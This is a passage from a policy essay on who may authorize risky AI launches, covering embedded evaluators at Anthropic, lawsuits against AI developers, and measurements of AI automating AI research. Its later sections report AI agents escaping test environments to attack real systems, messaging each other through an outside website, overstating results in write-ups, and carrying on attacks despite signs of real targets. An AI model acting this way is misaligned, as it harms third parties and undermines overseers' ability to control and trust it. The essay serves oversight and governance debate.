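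Critics said the call served Anthropic's own interests. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that the company wanted rules that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors. Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, had earlier called its approach "fear-based marketing". The analyst Holger Mueller asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead.

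These suspicions are reasonable, but a warning can be useful to a company and still be true. Many academics who would gain nothing from Anthropic's share sale also regard automated AI research as a severe risk. Anthropic has also sometimes accepted costs for its stated principles. Fudan University reports that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use, and expected the government's response to reduce its revenue by billions of dollars.

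A leading developer can profit from releasing a stronger model or from a pause that holds back its competitors. Its word is therefore weak evidence that a launch is safe or that everyone else should stop.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a partial answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). As the first step of a wider plan, he committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

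AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, followed within a week. The signatories, who included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, set five conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent of the company and keep full editorial control.
- Companies should admit several organizations with different expertise and let them disagree in public.
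- Evaluators should publish their methods and findings, and be able to speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies must not retaliate, and funding should be secure even after an unflattering report.
- Evaluators should see what senior staff doing similar risk assessments can see.

The letter bars payments that depend on the findings, but it does not require anyone other than the company to choose the evaluator.

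In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started receiving this access. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews.

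METR was able to disagree with its host in public. In November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers had less chance to judge who was right about the pace of research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers. That may be a good reason, but it leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement, much as they once relied on the physicists'.

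Some critics doubt that reviewers' judgement will stay independent. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, described how auditors get a desk, join the staff for drinks and find it hard to criticize their new friends. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

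That objection seems more serious. Friendships can affect bank supervisors too, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR can publicly disagree with a launch but cannot stop it.

Even a regulator with that power would have trouble finding staff. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes a Massachusetts bill that would require yearly audits of companies' safety practices and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. She reports that too few people are qualified to staff such a system, and that training more could take longer than many expect. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit work that none of its members understands.

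### What each remedy corrects

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers do not know about a reviewer's stake | The reviewer still has the stake |
| Separate funding | A critical report may cost the reviewer income | The developer may still choose the reviewer |
| Outside selection | Developers can pick sympathetic reviewers | Few qualified people have no ties to the field |
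| Paid opposing team | Nobody has the job of looking for flaws | Someone must judge between the teams |
| Science court | Interested experts judge their own dispute | Someone must still decide how much risk to accept |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 on average. When they had to disclose this incentive, they suggested about $24, and the guessers discounted the advice too little.

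Separate funding and outside selection of reviewers have better support, because audits became more truthful when the Gujarat researchers changed who paid and who chose the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which a new body would accredit and fund evaluators, whom companies now select for themselves. For a launch decision, that body would also have to guarantee reviewers access, because a developer that cannot choose its reviewer could still choose what the reviewer sees.

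In *Might a Laboratory Experiment Destroy Planet Earth?* (2000), the physicist Francesco Calogero proposed an opposing team for colliders. Such a team would have the job of finding flaws, and its members should earn the same whether or not the launch goes ahead, so that they don't gain from a no. The team would also need to start early. The Thiokol engineers argued against the shuttle launch only hours beforehand, so they had to use whatever data they already had.

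In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a science court, which would add neutral judges to technical disputes. Scientists on each side would argue their case and question each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields. The panel would rule only on the facts and leave policy to elected officials. No government has set up a permanent science court. Because so many particle physicists depend on CERN, the judges in a dispute over a collider might come from astronomy or statistics, which would partly avoid the conflict of interest.

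Johnson would rather use ordinary courts. He thinks a judge can spot signs of haste or self-interest in a safety review without redoing the physics. Courts can also force both sides to hand over documents, which METR cannot do.

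## Court rulings, treaties and opinion surveys: who may accept a risk for everyone

Opponents of the LHC had already tried the ordinary courts that Johnson favours. They sued in Switzerland, Germany and the United States, and applied to the European Court of Human Rights. They lost everywhere, and by the end of 2010 no court had heard expert evidence on whether the collider was safe.

### How the collider cases ended

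In Zurich the obstacle was CERN's immunity. Its treaties with Switzerland and France protect it from legal process in both countries, as *The Black Hole Case* explains. CERN must offer outsiders another way to settle disputes, such as arbitration, but it designs the procedure itself, and no objector seems to have tried it.

In August 2008 opponents asked the Strasbourg court for an emergency order. The court refused in a brief email that gave no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the judges considered the science.

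The American case, *Sancho v. US Department of Energy*, began in Hawaii the same year. One of the two plaintiffs was Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* had started the argument over RHIC. The plaintiffs relied on a law that requires an environmental impact statement before any major federal action, so a win would only have paused the project until officials had written one. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in September 2008 because the US government's share in the LHC was too small for the law to apply. She wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics.

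Wagner appealed and lost again in August 2010, nine months after the LHC's first collisions. The appeals court held that he lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because he had not shown a "credible threat of harm". It added that the United States was only an observer at CERN and did not control it, so the lack of an impact statement could not cause the Earth's destruction. The judges did not examine the physics, although the credibility of the threat depended on it.

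Germany's Constitutional Court came closest to addressing the science. A German woman wanted her government to use its vote at CERN to stop the collider experiments. In February 2010 the court declined to take up her complaint because she had not given a coherent account of how the collider could kill her. It held that a general mistrust of physical laws is not enough, and that a critic must engage with the accepted science at a professional level. The judges reasoned that the size of the feared harm did not excuse her from this, because otherwise anyone could stop any research by describing a bad enough disaster.

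That is a reasonable answer to invented dangers, but it puts the burden of proof on an outsider who has no access to the project's data and may have only months to prepare. The biologists who warned about mirror life wanted the opposite rule, which requires whoever wants to proceed to show that doing so is safe.

Experiments run by the US government are also hard to challenge in court. Agencies are immune from most suits unless Congress has waived the immunity. One waiver, the Federal Tort Claims Act, allows only compensation after the harm and excludes policy judgements, such as how much risk an experiment may carry. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts review what agencies do, but it contains almost nothing about dangerous experiments, so judges can easily decline to intervene. Congress passed both laws in June 1946, before agencies did research on today's scale. Johnson wants courts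 to stop deferring to the agency's own view of the risk.

### Judging the review instead of the physics

American judges sometimes stop an activity merely because it is dangerous. In 1946 a federal appeals court heard a case about a Kentucky coal mine that might cause a landslide onto a railway. The trial judge had refused to stop the digging, partly because a slide was very unlikely to hit a passing train. The appeals court reversed him, writing, "A court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds."

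Taken literally, that principle would forbid almost everything. A common test for a temporary injunction is more useful. The judge considers whether the plaintiff has raised serious questions, and whether refusing the order would do far more harm than granting it. The end of the world outweighs any delay to an experiment, so the outcome depends on whether the questions are serious. The judge may have to decide that at a hearing ten days after the defendant learns of the request.

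Expert witnesses help courts less than usual here. *The Black Hole Case* points out that American courts screen scientific evidence partly by whether the theory behind it is testable. The critics' theory predicts that the collider will destroy the Earth, and the only direct test is to run the collider.

Johnson proposes that the judge examine how the safety argument came about. The judge would ask whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the scientists might have made mistakes, been too credulous or neglected a danger, and whether self-interest might have influenced them. Lawyers are used to proving such things. In the collider cases, they could have shown that new theories undermined the 1999 argument about black holes within a few years. They could also have shown that the Brookhaven panel misdescribed its own bounds in its first draft, and that a panel member led an experiment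 at the machine under review.

An obvious weakness of the method is that most large projects would show some of these warning signs. A biased team can also be right. The judge would still have to decide how many signs are enough, and the four questions provide no way to convert them into a probability. The questions seem better suited to supporting a limited order, such as a delay while an independent team checks the argument, than a permanent ban.

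### The suit against AI developers

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a California court for an injunction against a group of AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants. The other plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

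The California nonprofits want a court to ban the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best on the day of filing. They also want a separate order that, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), would forbid the companies to let AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones. That order would cover closed-loop self-improvement and probably much delegated research.

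California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court stop unlawful or unfair business practices, so the plaintiffs do not need a statute that bans recursive self-improvement by name. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the release of systems that can escape their developers' control. The complaint also calls the companies' conduct a public nuisance, the legal term for something that endangers the health, safety or property of a whole community.

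A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, so the suit may get past the obstacle that stopped Wagner.

This lawsuit has other advantages over the collider cases. The defendants are companies that do business in California, and no treaty shields them. The plaintiffs can also quote the defendants on the danger. In their complaint, they cite an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that there is a roughly 25% chance the future of AI goes "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's warning, in a document for its share sale, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company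 would struggle to convince a judge that its own warnings are not credible. But Amodei's figure is about AI in general, so it does not measure the danger from any one company's next model.

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California is suing OpenAI over the attack, partly under the same law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable, rather than the work of rogue machines, because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This is a familiar kind of negligence case, whereas the nonprofits have to persuade a judge about a much larger harm that has not occurred.

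Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems substantial but thinks the freeze the nonprofits seek will be considerably harder to win. He objects that the complaint equates not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it, although people safely use aircraft and medicines that nobody can predict perfectly. The proposed order would also need an agreed measure of "more capable", and it would not bind developers outside the case.

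By 13 November no judge had ruled, and no defendant had filed a response. In September, Florida had asked another court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was also pending. The request may still have had some effect. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report that OpenAI paused training its most capable models after the filing and said it would not resume until it had more safeguards. A separate suit accuses four of the developers of illegally agreeing to slow AI down.

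### What states owe one another

If the nonprofits win, a judge in San Francisco will have made a decision on behalf of people in every country. International law gives other governments a say in some dangerous activities, though usually this is only a right to be consulted.

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires a state to consult other states before it or its nationals do something in space that it has reason to believe could harmfully interfere with those states' peaceful activities there. States had in mind a 1963 communications experiment in which the United States put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit over the protests of astronomers. The article does not say what happens if the consultations fail, so the state can then go ahead.

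The Espoo Convention of 1991 sets rules for physical projects such as nuclear power stations, oil refineries and large dams. A government planning one must notify any member state that could suffer significant environmental harm, give the public there the same chance to comment as its own public, and take the comments into account. The planning government then makes the decision itself. AI is not on the convention's list of projects, and the United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

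States outside the convention have a similar duty. In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled on a pulp mill that Uruguay had allowed a Finnish company to build on a river shared with Argentina. The court held that general international law requires an environmental assessment of any industrial project that may do significant harm across a border. It found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify and negotiate, but let the mill keep running. It also held that Argentina could not block construction once the period for negotiation ended.

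The rules that best fit a launch decision are draft articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001. They include activities with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". A state would have to authorize such an activity in advance, assess the risk, notify the states likely to be affected, and wait up to six months for their reply. If they disagreed, the state could proceed as long as it took their interests into account. The articles are not a binding treaty. They also cover only harm through physical consequences, so they might not apply to an AI system that gradually took over a country's economy, though they might apply to one that helped someone release a pathogen.

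None of these rules creates a veto, and neither did the Antarctic procedure under which Russia drilled into Lake Vostok. Governments do have a veto in some narrower matters, such as shipments of hazardous waste, which a country can refuse under the Basel Convention. This works because a shipment has a destination, so only a few governments need to agree. A self-improving AI process could affect every country, so the same principle would give nearly 200 governments a veto. As in the earlier calculation about vetoes, at least one of them would probably block even a beneficial launch.

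### Four grounds for accepting a risk

Behind these procedures are different ideas about legitimacy, the standing to accept a risk on behalf of the people exposed to it.

The most demanding standard is individual consent. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that prominent researchers regard building superintelligence without the explicit consent of all humanity as an impermissible imposition. Consent works in medicine because a patient can refuse an operation without preventing anyone else from having one, but nobody can opt out of a process that affects the whole world, and future people cannot be asked. If one refusal were enough to stop the process, a healthy person could deny a dying one the chance of a cure. People do impose small risks on strangers without asking, such as by driving, and the law makes them pay for any injury, but compensation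 would be impossible after an extinction.

Democratic authorization replaces unanimous agreement with a fair vote. People who lose a vote have reason to accept the result because they had an equal say and can try to reverse it later. An irreversible launch removes the chance to reverse the result, and a vote in one country gives foreigners neither that chance nor an equal say. Rost also describes the view, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that governments must justify their use of power with reasons that citizens can accept. If only the developer's own staff can follow the safety argument, voters cannot judge those reasons. Expertise alone does not give anyone the right to be in charge, and the philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy".

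Representation by states would include people outside the developer's country, but it can still leave many people out. CERN's council, for example, gave each of 20 European member states one vote, and most decisions needed only a simple majority. If the LHC had been dangerous, those governments would have accepted the risk for billions of people in countries with no vote. Giving every state a vote would help, but Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would then have the same vote as India, with over 1.4 billion. Many governments also cannot claim to speak for their citizens because those citizens have no way to remove them, and future people cannot vote for any government.

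The remaining ground is fair distribution, which requires that people who bear a risk share in its benefits. Extinction would kill everyone alive, but the gains from AI would go disproportionately to the owners of AI companies and the countries that host them. Medical benefits would also be uneven, since old and sick people have more to gain from an earlier launch than healthy young people do. A developer could share its profits in advance, but this would not satisfy people who would refuse the risk for any amount of money. Future people would benefit if the launch went well but would never exist if it caused extinction, and philosophers disagree about whether that would wrong them.

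A fifth idea, fiduciary duty, fits future people better. A fiduciary, like a child's guardian, must act in the interest of people who may not have chosen the fiduciary. But Rost points out that such an arrangement must also be revocable, and an irreversible launch is not. He is asking whether a superintelligent AI could legitimately govern people, but the requirement applies equally to people who make an irreversible choice for others.

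No procedure could fully satisfy any of these theories, but some would come closer than others. A company that decides alone acts without a vote, the consent of outsiders or a mandate from other states, and it keeps much of the profit. A decision by many governments, after public debate and with a binding promise to share the benefits, would partly satisfy each theory.

### What experts and the public think

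Surveys can show how far people would agree to a launch if somebody asked them, although the answers depend heavily on the question.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the largest survey of experts. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. They asked other respondents for the probability of the same outcome resulting from a human inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. This narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the wording alone seems to have doubled the answer.

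In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while "superforecasters", chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions, put it at 0.38%. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other and hardly moved. Both estimates predate the recent advances in AI. They also cover AI as a whole, so a reviewer cannot use them to determine the risk of launching a particular system.

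The American public is less hopeful about AI than AI experts are. In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who would accept a launch after enough evidence and people who would never accept one. The institute also runs a public statement against building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Rost reports that the statement has more than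 133,000 signatures. This shows that many people care about the issue, but people who choose to sign are not a representative sample.

Even a perfect poll could not authorize a launch. A respondent who answers in a few minutes has not seen the safety argument and has not agreed to be bound by the result. Both polls of the public covered only Americans, who are about 4% of the people at risk. Even 90% support would not give the majority the right to risk the lives of the other 10%. Polls can more credibly count against a launch, because a developer that claims to act for humanity has to explain why most of the people polled would rather wait.

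Citizens' assemblies address the lack of information, because their members, chosen by lottery, hear from experts and debate before making recommendations. In early 2024, 60 randomly chosen Belgians spent three weekends discussing what the European Union should do about AI, though they did not consider whether to permit a specific system. In 2021, the Global Assembly on the climate crisis used a lottery weighted by population to bring together 100 people from 49 countries, mostly online. They presented a declaration at that year's United Nations climate summit, but no government had promised to follow it.

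## Measurements of AI doing AI research, and who decides now

A citizens' assembly or a council of states could authorize a launch only if there were a particular moment at which to ask it, and with self-improving AI there may never be one. Companies already use AI for much of their research and keep giving it more to do. Measured gains from this use range from eightfold to almost none, mainly because the measurements count different things.

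### Code, speed and judgement at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. Before February 2025, the share was a few per cent. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic conceded that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because a line count ignores quality.

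In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff to compare how much they produced with its strongest model to how much they would produce without any AI. The median answer was four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), an outside reviewer of an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that a staff survey in that report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people judge their own speed badly.

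Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the line count instead. He concluded that if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, every economic model he tried implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption that a line has kept its value is also doubtful, because engineers now use Claude for jobs that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

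Some of Anthropic's other tests come closer to research. In one, Claude receives code that trains a small model and must make it run faster. Its average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup. In the study of whether weak models can supervise strong ones, AI agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in about a week. But the agents' method did not work as well on full-sized models, and in both tests people set the goal and the scoring in advance.

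Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether Claude's step or the researcher's was better. The best model of April 2026 beat the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Nobody in the middle of a project knows which kind of moment it is, so neither figure shows whether Claude would have run the project better.

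### The pace of progress

By August, Anthropic was estimating how much AI sped up its overall progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report put the speedup at less than a factor of two. In a confidential version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

METR then examined the question from inside the company. Its main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

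The result depends on the method, since other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. It also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change in the rate. People outside the company may therefore notice an acceleration late.

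METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

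METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment. The assessment therefore cannot show whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities, which matters to anyone who expects AI to solve the safety problems of its successors.

### Finished tasks and failed inventions

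OpenAI measures how often AI agents finish the work its researchers give them. In its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded in real sessions, and the analysis left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. A second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed in November.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the newer figures. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

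Researchers presumably delegate the tasks they expect agents to manage, so these tasks are not a random sample of research. They may also delegate harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. The tasks include little high-level planning, which was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output in August. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI itself says people are still central to AI development.

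In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, directly tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a bad sign for a closed loop because later systems would build on those write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the human method, and neither fully solved the task.

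Another experiment suggests the same thing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. It reports two case studies in which agents instead took on the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected their work both times.

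| Measurement | What it counts | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Lines added per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Whether the code is useful |
| Staff survey at Anthropic, March 2026 | Researchers' estimates of their own output | 4 times as much | Errors in self-assessment |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Growth in combined benchmark scores | About 1.9 times the earlier pace | Work without clear answers |
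| Tasks at OpenAI, October 2026 | Delegated tasks finished without help | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks | Deciding which tasks to do |
| Epoch AI's test, October 2026 | Gain from a newly invented training method | 2% and 15% of the human method's gain | Routine improvements |

These results are compatible. Faster coding doesn't make an experiment finish sooner, and Anthropic found that reviewing so much code had become a bottleneck. A company can also improve its models twice as fast through many small changes, even if those models can't invent a major new method.

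The disagreement is about how much such inventions matter. Anthropic argues that they arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, the weakness Epoch's test found would do little to slow the acceleration. If progress depends more on rare new ideas, the pace should fall once researchers have used up the current ones. None of these measurements settles which view is right. METR compared only two periods, which is too few to show whether the acceleration is self-reinforcing.

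Better measurements may not come soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One reason is that models are approaching the maximum score on existing tests.

### A slope or a series of steps

On one reading, there is no launch to authorize, because AI's share of AI research grows a little whenever an engineer trusts an agent with a longer task, and nobody could name the day self-improvement started. This gradual process could still be quick. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

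On the other reading, people can identify the steps by which they give up control. Ability may grow smoothly, but someone has to change a permission, a budget or a rule before AI can use it in certain ways. For example, a company could let AI systems:

- change the code for training the next model without human review
- decide which experiments get computing power
- choose the design and data for the next large training run
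- hand over the research to the new model without human approval

The last two look most like a launch, because together they let a system choose and train its successor without human selection. They are also easy to observe, because a large training run ties up expensive computers for months and somebody has to plan and pay for it.

The second reading seems more useful for deciding who should authorize what, but it has two weaknesses. One is that human approval can become a formality. If agents write more code than people can read, reviewers may approve changes they don't understand, and the company will then have given up control without changing any rule. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer already reads every proposed change. The company calculated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Using it is therefore sensible, but having it also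 makes the human check easier to neglect.

The other weakness is that a rule covering one model may only shift the research to other models. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run a model called Astra, after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, Astra's computing power in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the difference, so total use hardly changed.

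### Company thresholds

For now, the companies decide. OpenAI writes that people there still choose whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" its systems. In July, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down part of its training system and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, which shows that a company can stop work in progress. OpenAI also writes that the choice to pursue rapid self-improvement must depend on "informed democratic choices", but voters currently have no procedure for making such a choice. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

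Each of the three leading American developers has written its own capability thresholds for self-improvement.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for models that do AI research. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The company must then protect the model against theft. A model reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if, for several months in a row, it produces new model generations in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders decide.

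Anthropic's threshold, in a policy that took effect in July 2026, is based on the pace of progress. According to Cotra, the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Crossing the threshold does not necessarily stop anything. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to hold back models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It now publishes risk reports in which it argues that the danger is low.

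Anthropic judges for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. In the filing for its share sale, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the public report that Anthropic seemed to have met it already. According to Brinsa, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. With an indicator so close to two, the outcome depends on small choices about which benchmarks to include and which period to compare, and Anthropic makes those choices while being affected by the result.

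Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has separate levels for accelerating and automating AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it can fully replace any team of Google's AI researchers at a similar cost. At either level, the framework calls for stronger security and, before large-scale use inside the company, a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough. An internal body reviews the safety case. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Google listed neither level as reached for Gemini 4 Argon. FutureSearch put the chance that Google will report reaching one of them by the end of 2027 at about 30%.

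A company could double its pace while people still chose every experiment, which might cross Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's "Critical" level. A company that let AI choose and train its successor could cross neither threshold if its pace were slower.

### What the law requires inside a company

Most AI laws apply when a company releases a model to the public. Self-improvement could happen entirely before that.

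California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their own models. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains the largest models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer assesses the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any such assessment, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

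But the act lets the developer define its own thresholds, and the state cannot refuse permission for a training run. The act's incident reporting rules are also narrow. A developer that loses control of a model generally has to report it only if someone is injured or dies. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that can be a reportable incident even without an injury, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

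The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties apply once a model is on the European market, and the act exempts research and development before then. Its preamble also exempts purely internal use, unless that use is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. Using a model to design its successor might be essential, because the company will sell the successor, but the text is unclear on this. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the act's computing threshold, which can happen during training. This notice does not give the Commission power to veto the training run.

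New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates a state office to oversee developers. Neither law requires a licence to develop a model.

### When the test environment was not isolated

Developers have to test whether a model can break into computer systems. The usual argument that such a test is safe is that the test environment has no connection to real systems, so the model can attack only practice targets. This argument failed several times in 2026.

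Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the test to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) counts three major incidents in which agents got out of environments meant to contain them. In one, OpenAI's agents used an outside website to exchange messages about their tasks. He objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word hides other important issues.

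In Ord and colleagues' terms, the argument failed at the model stage. The testers understood how networks work, but their picture of this network left out a connection. A mistake in a collider's safety argument would probably have been harmless, but in these tests people had told a capable AI model to attack what it could reach, so a mistake about what it could reach led almost directly to harm.

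A second safeguard failed at the same time. A well-behaved model should stop when it sees signs that its targets are real. Anthropic found that its models discounted such signs and recklessly carried on with the task, though they did not try to hide what they did. Telling the models that everything was simulated probably made this more likely. The two safeguards were therefore not independent, and multiplying their separate failure rates would have made the test look much safer than it was.

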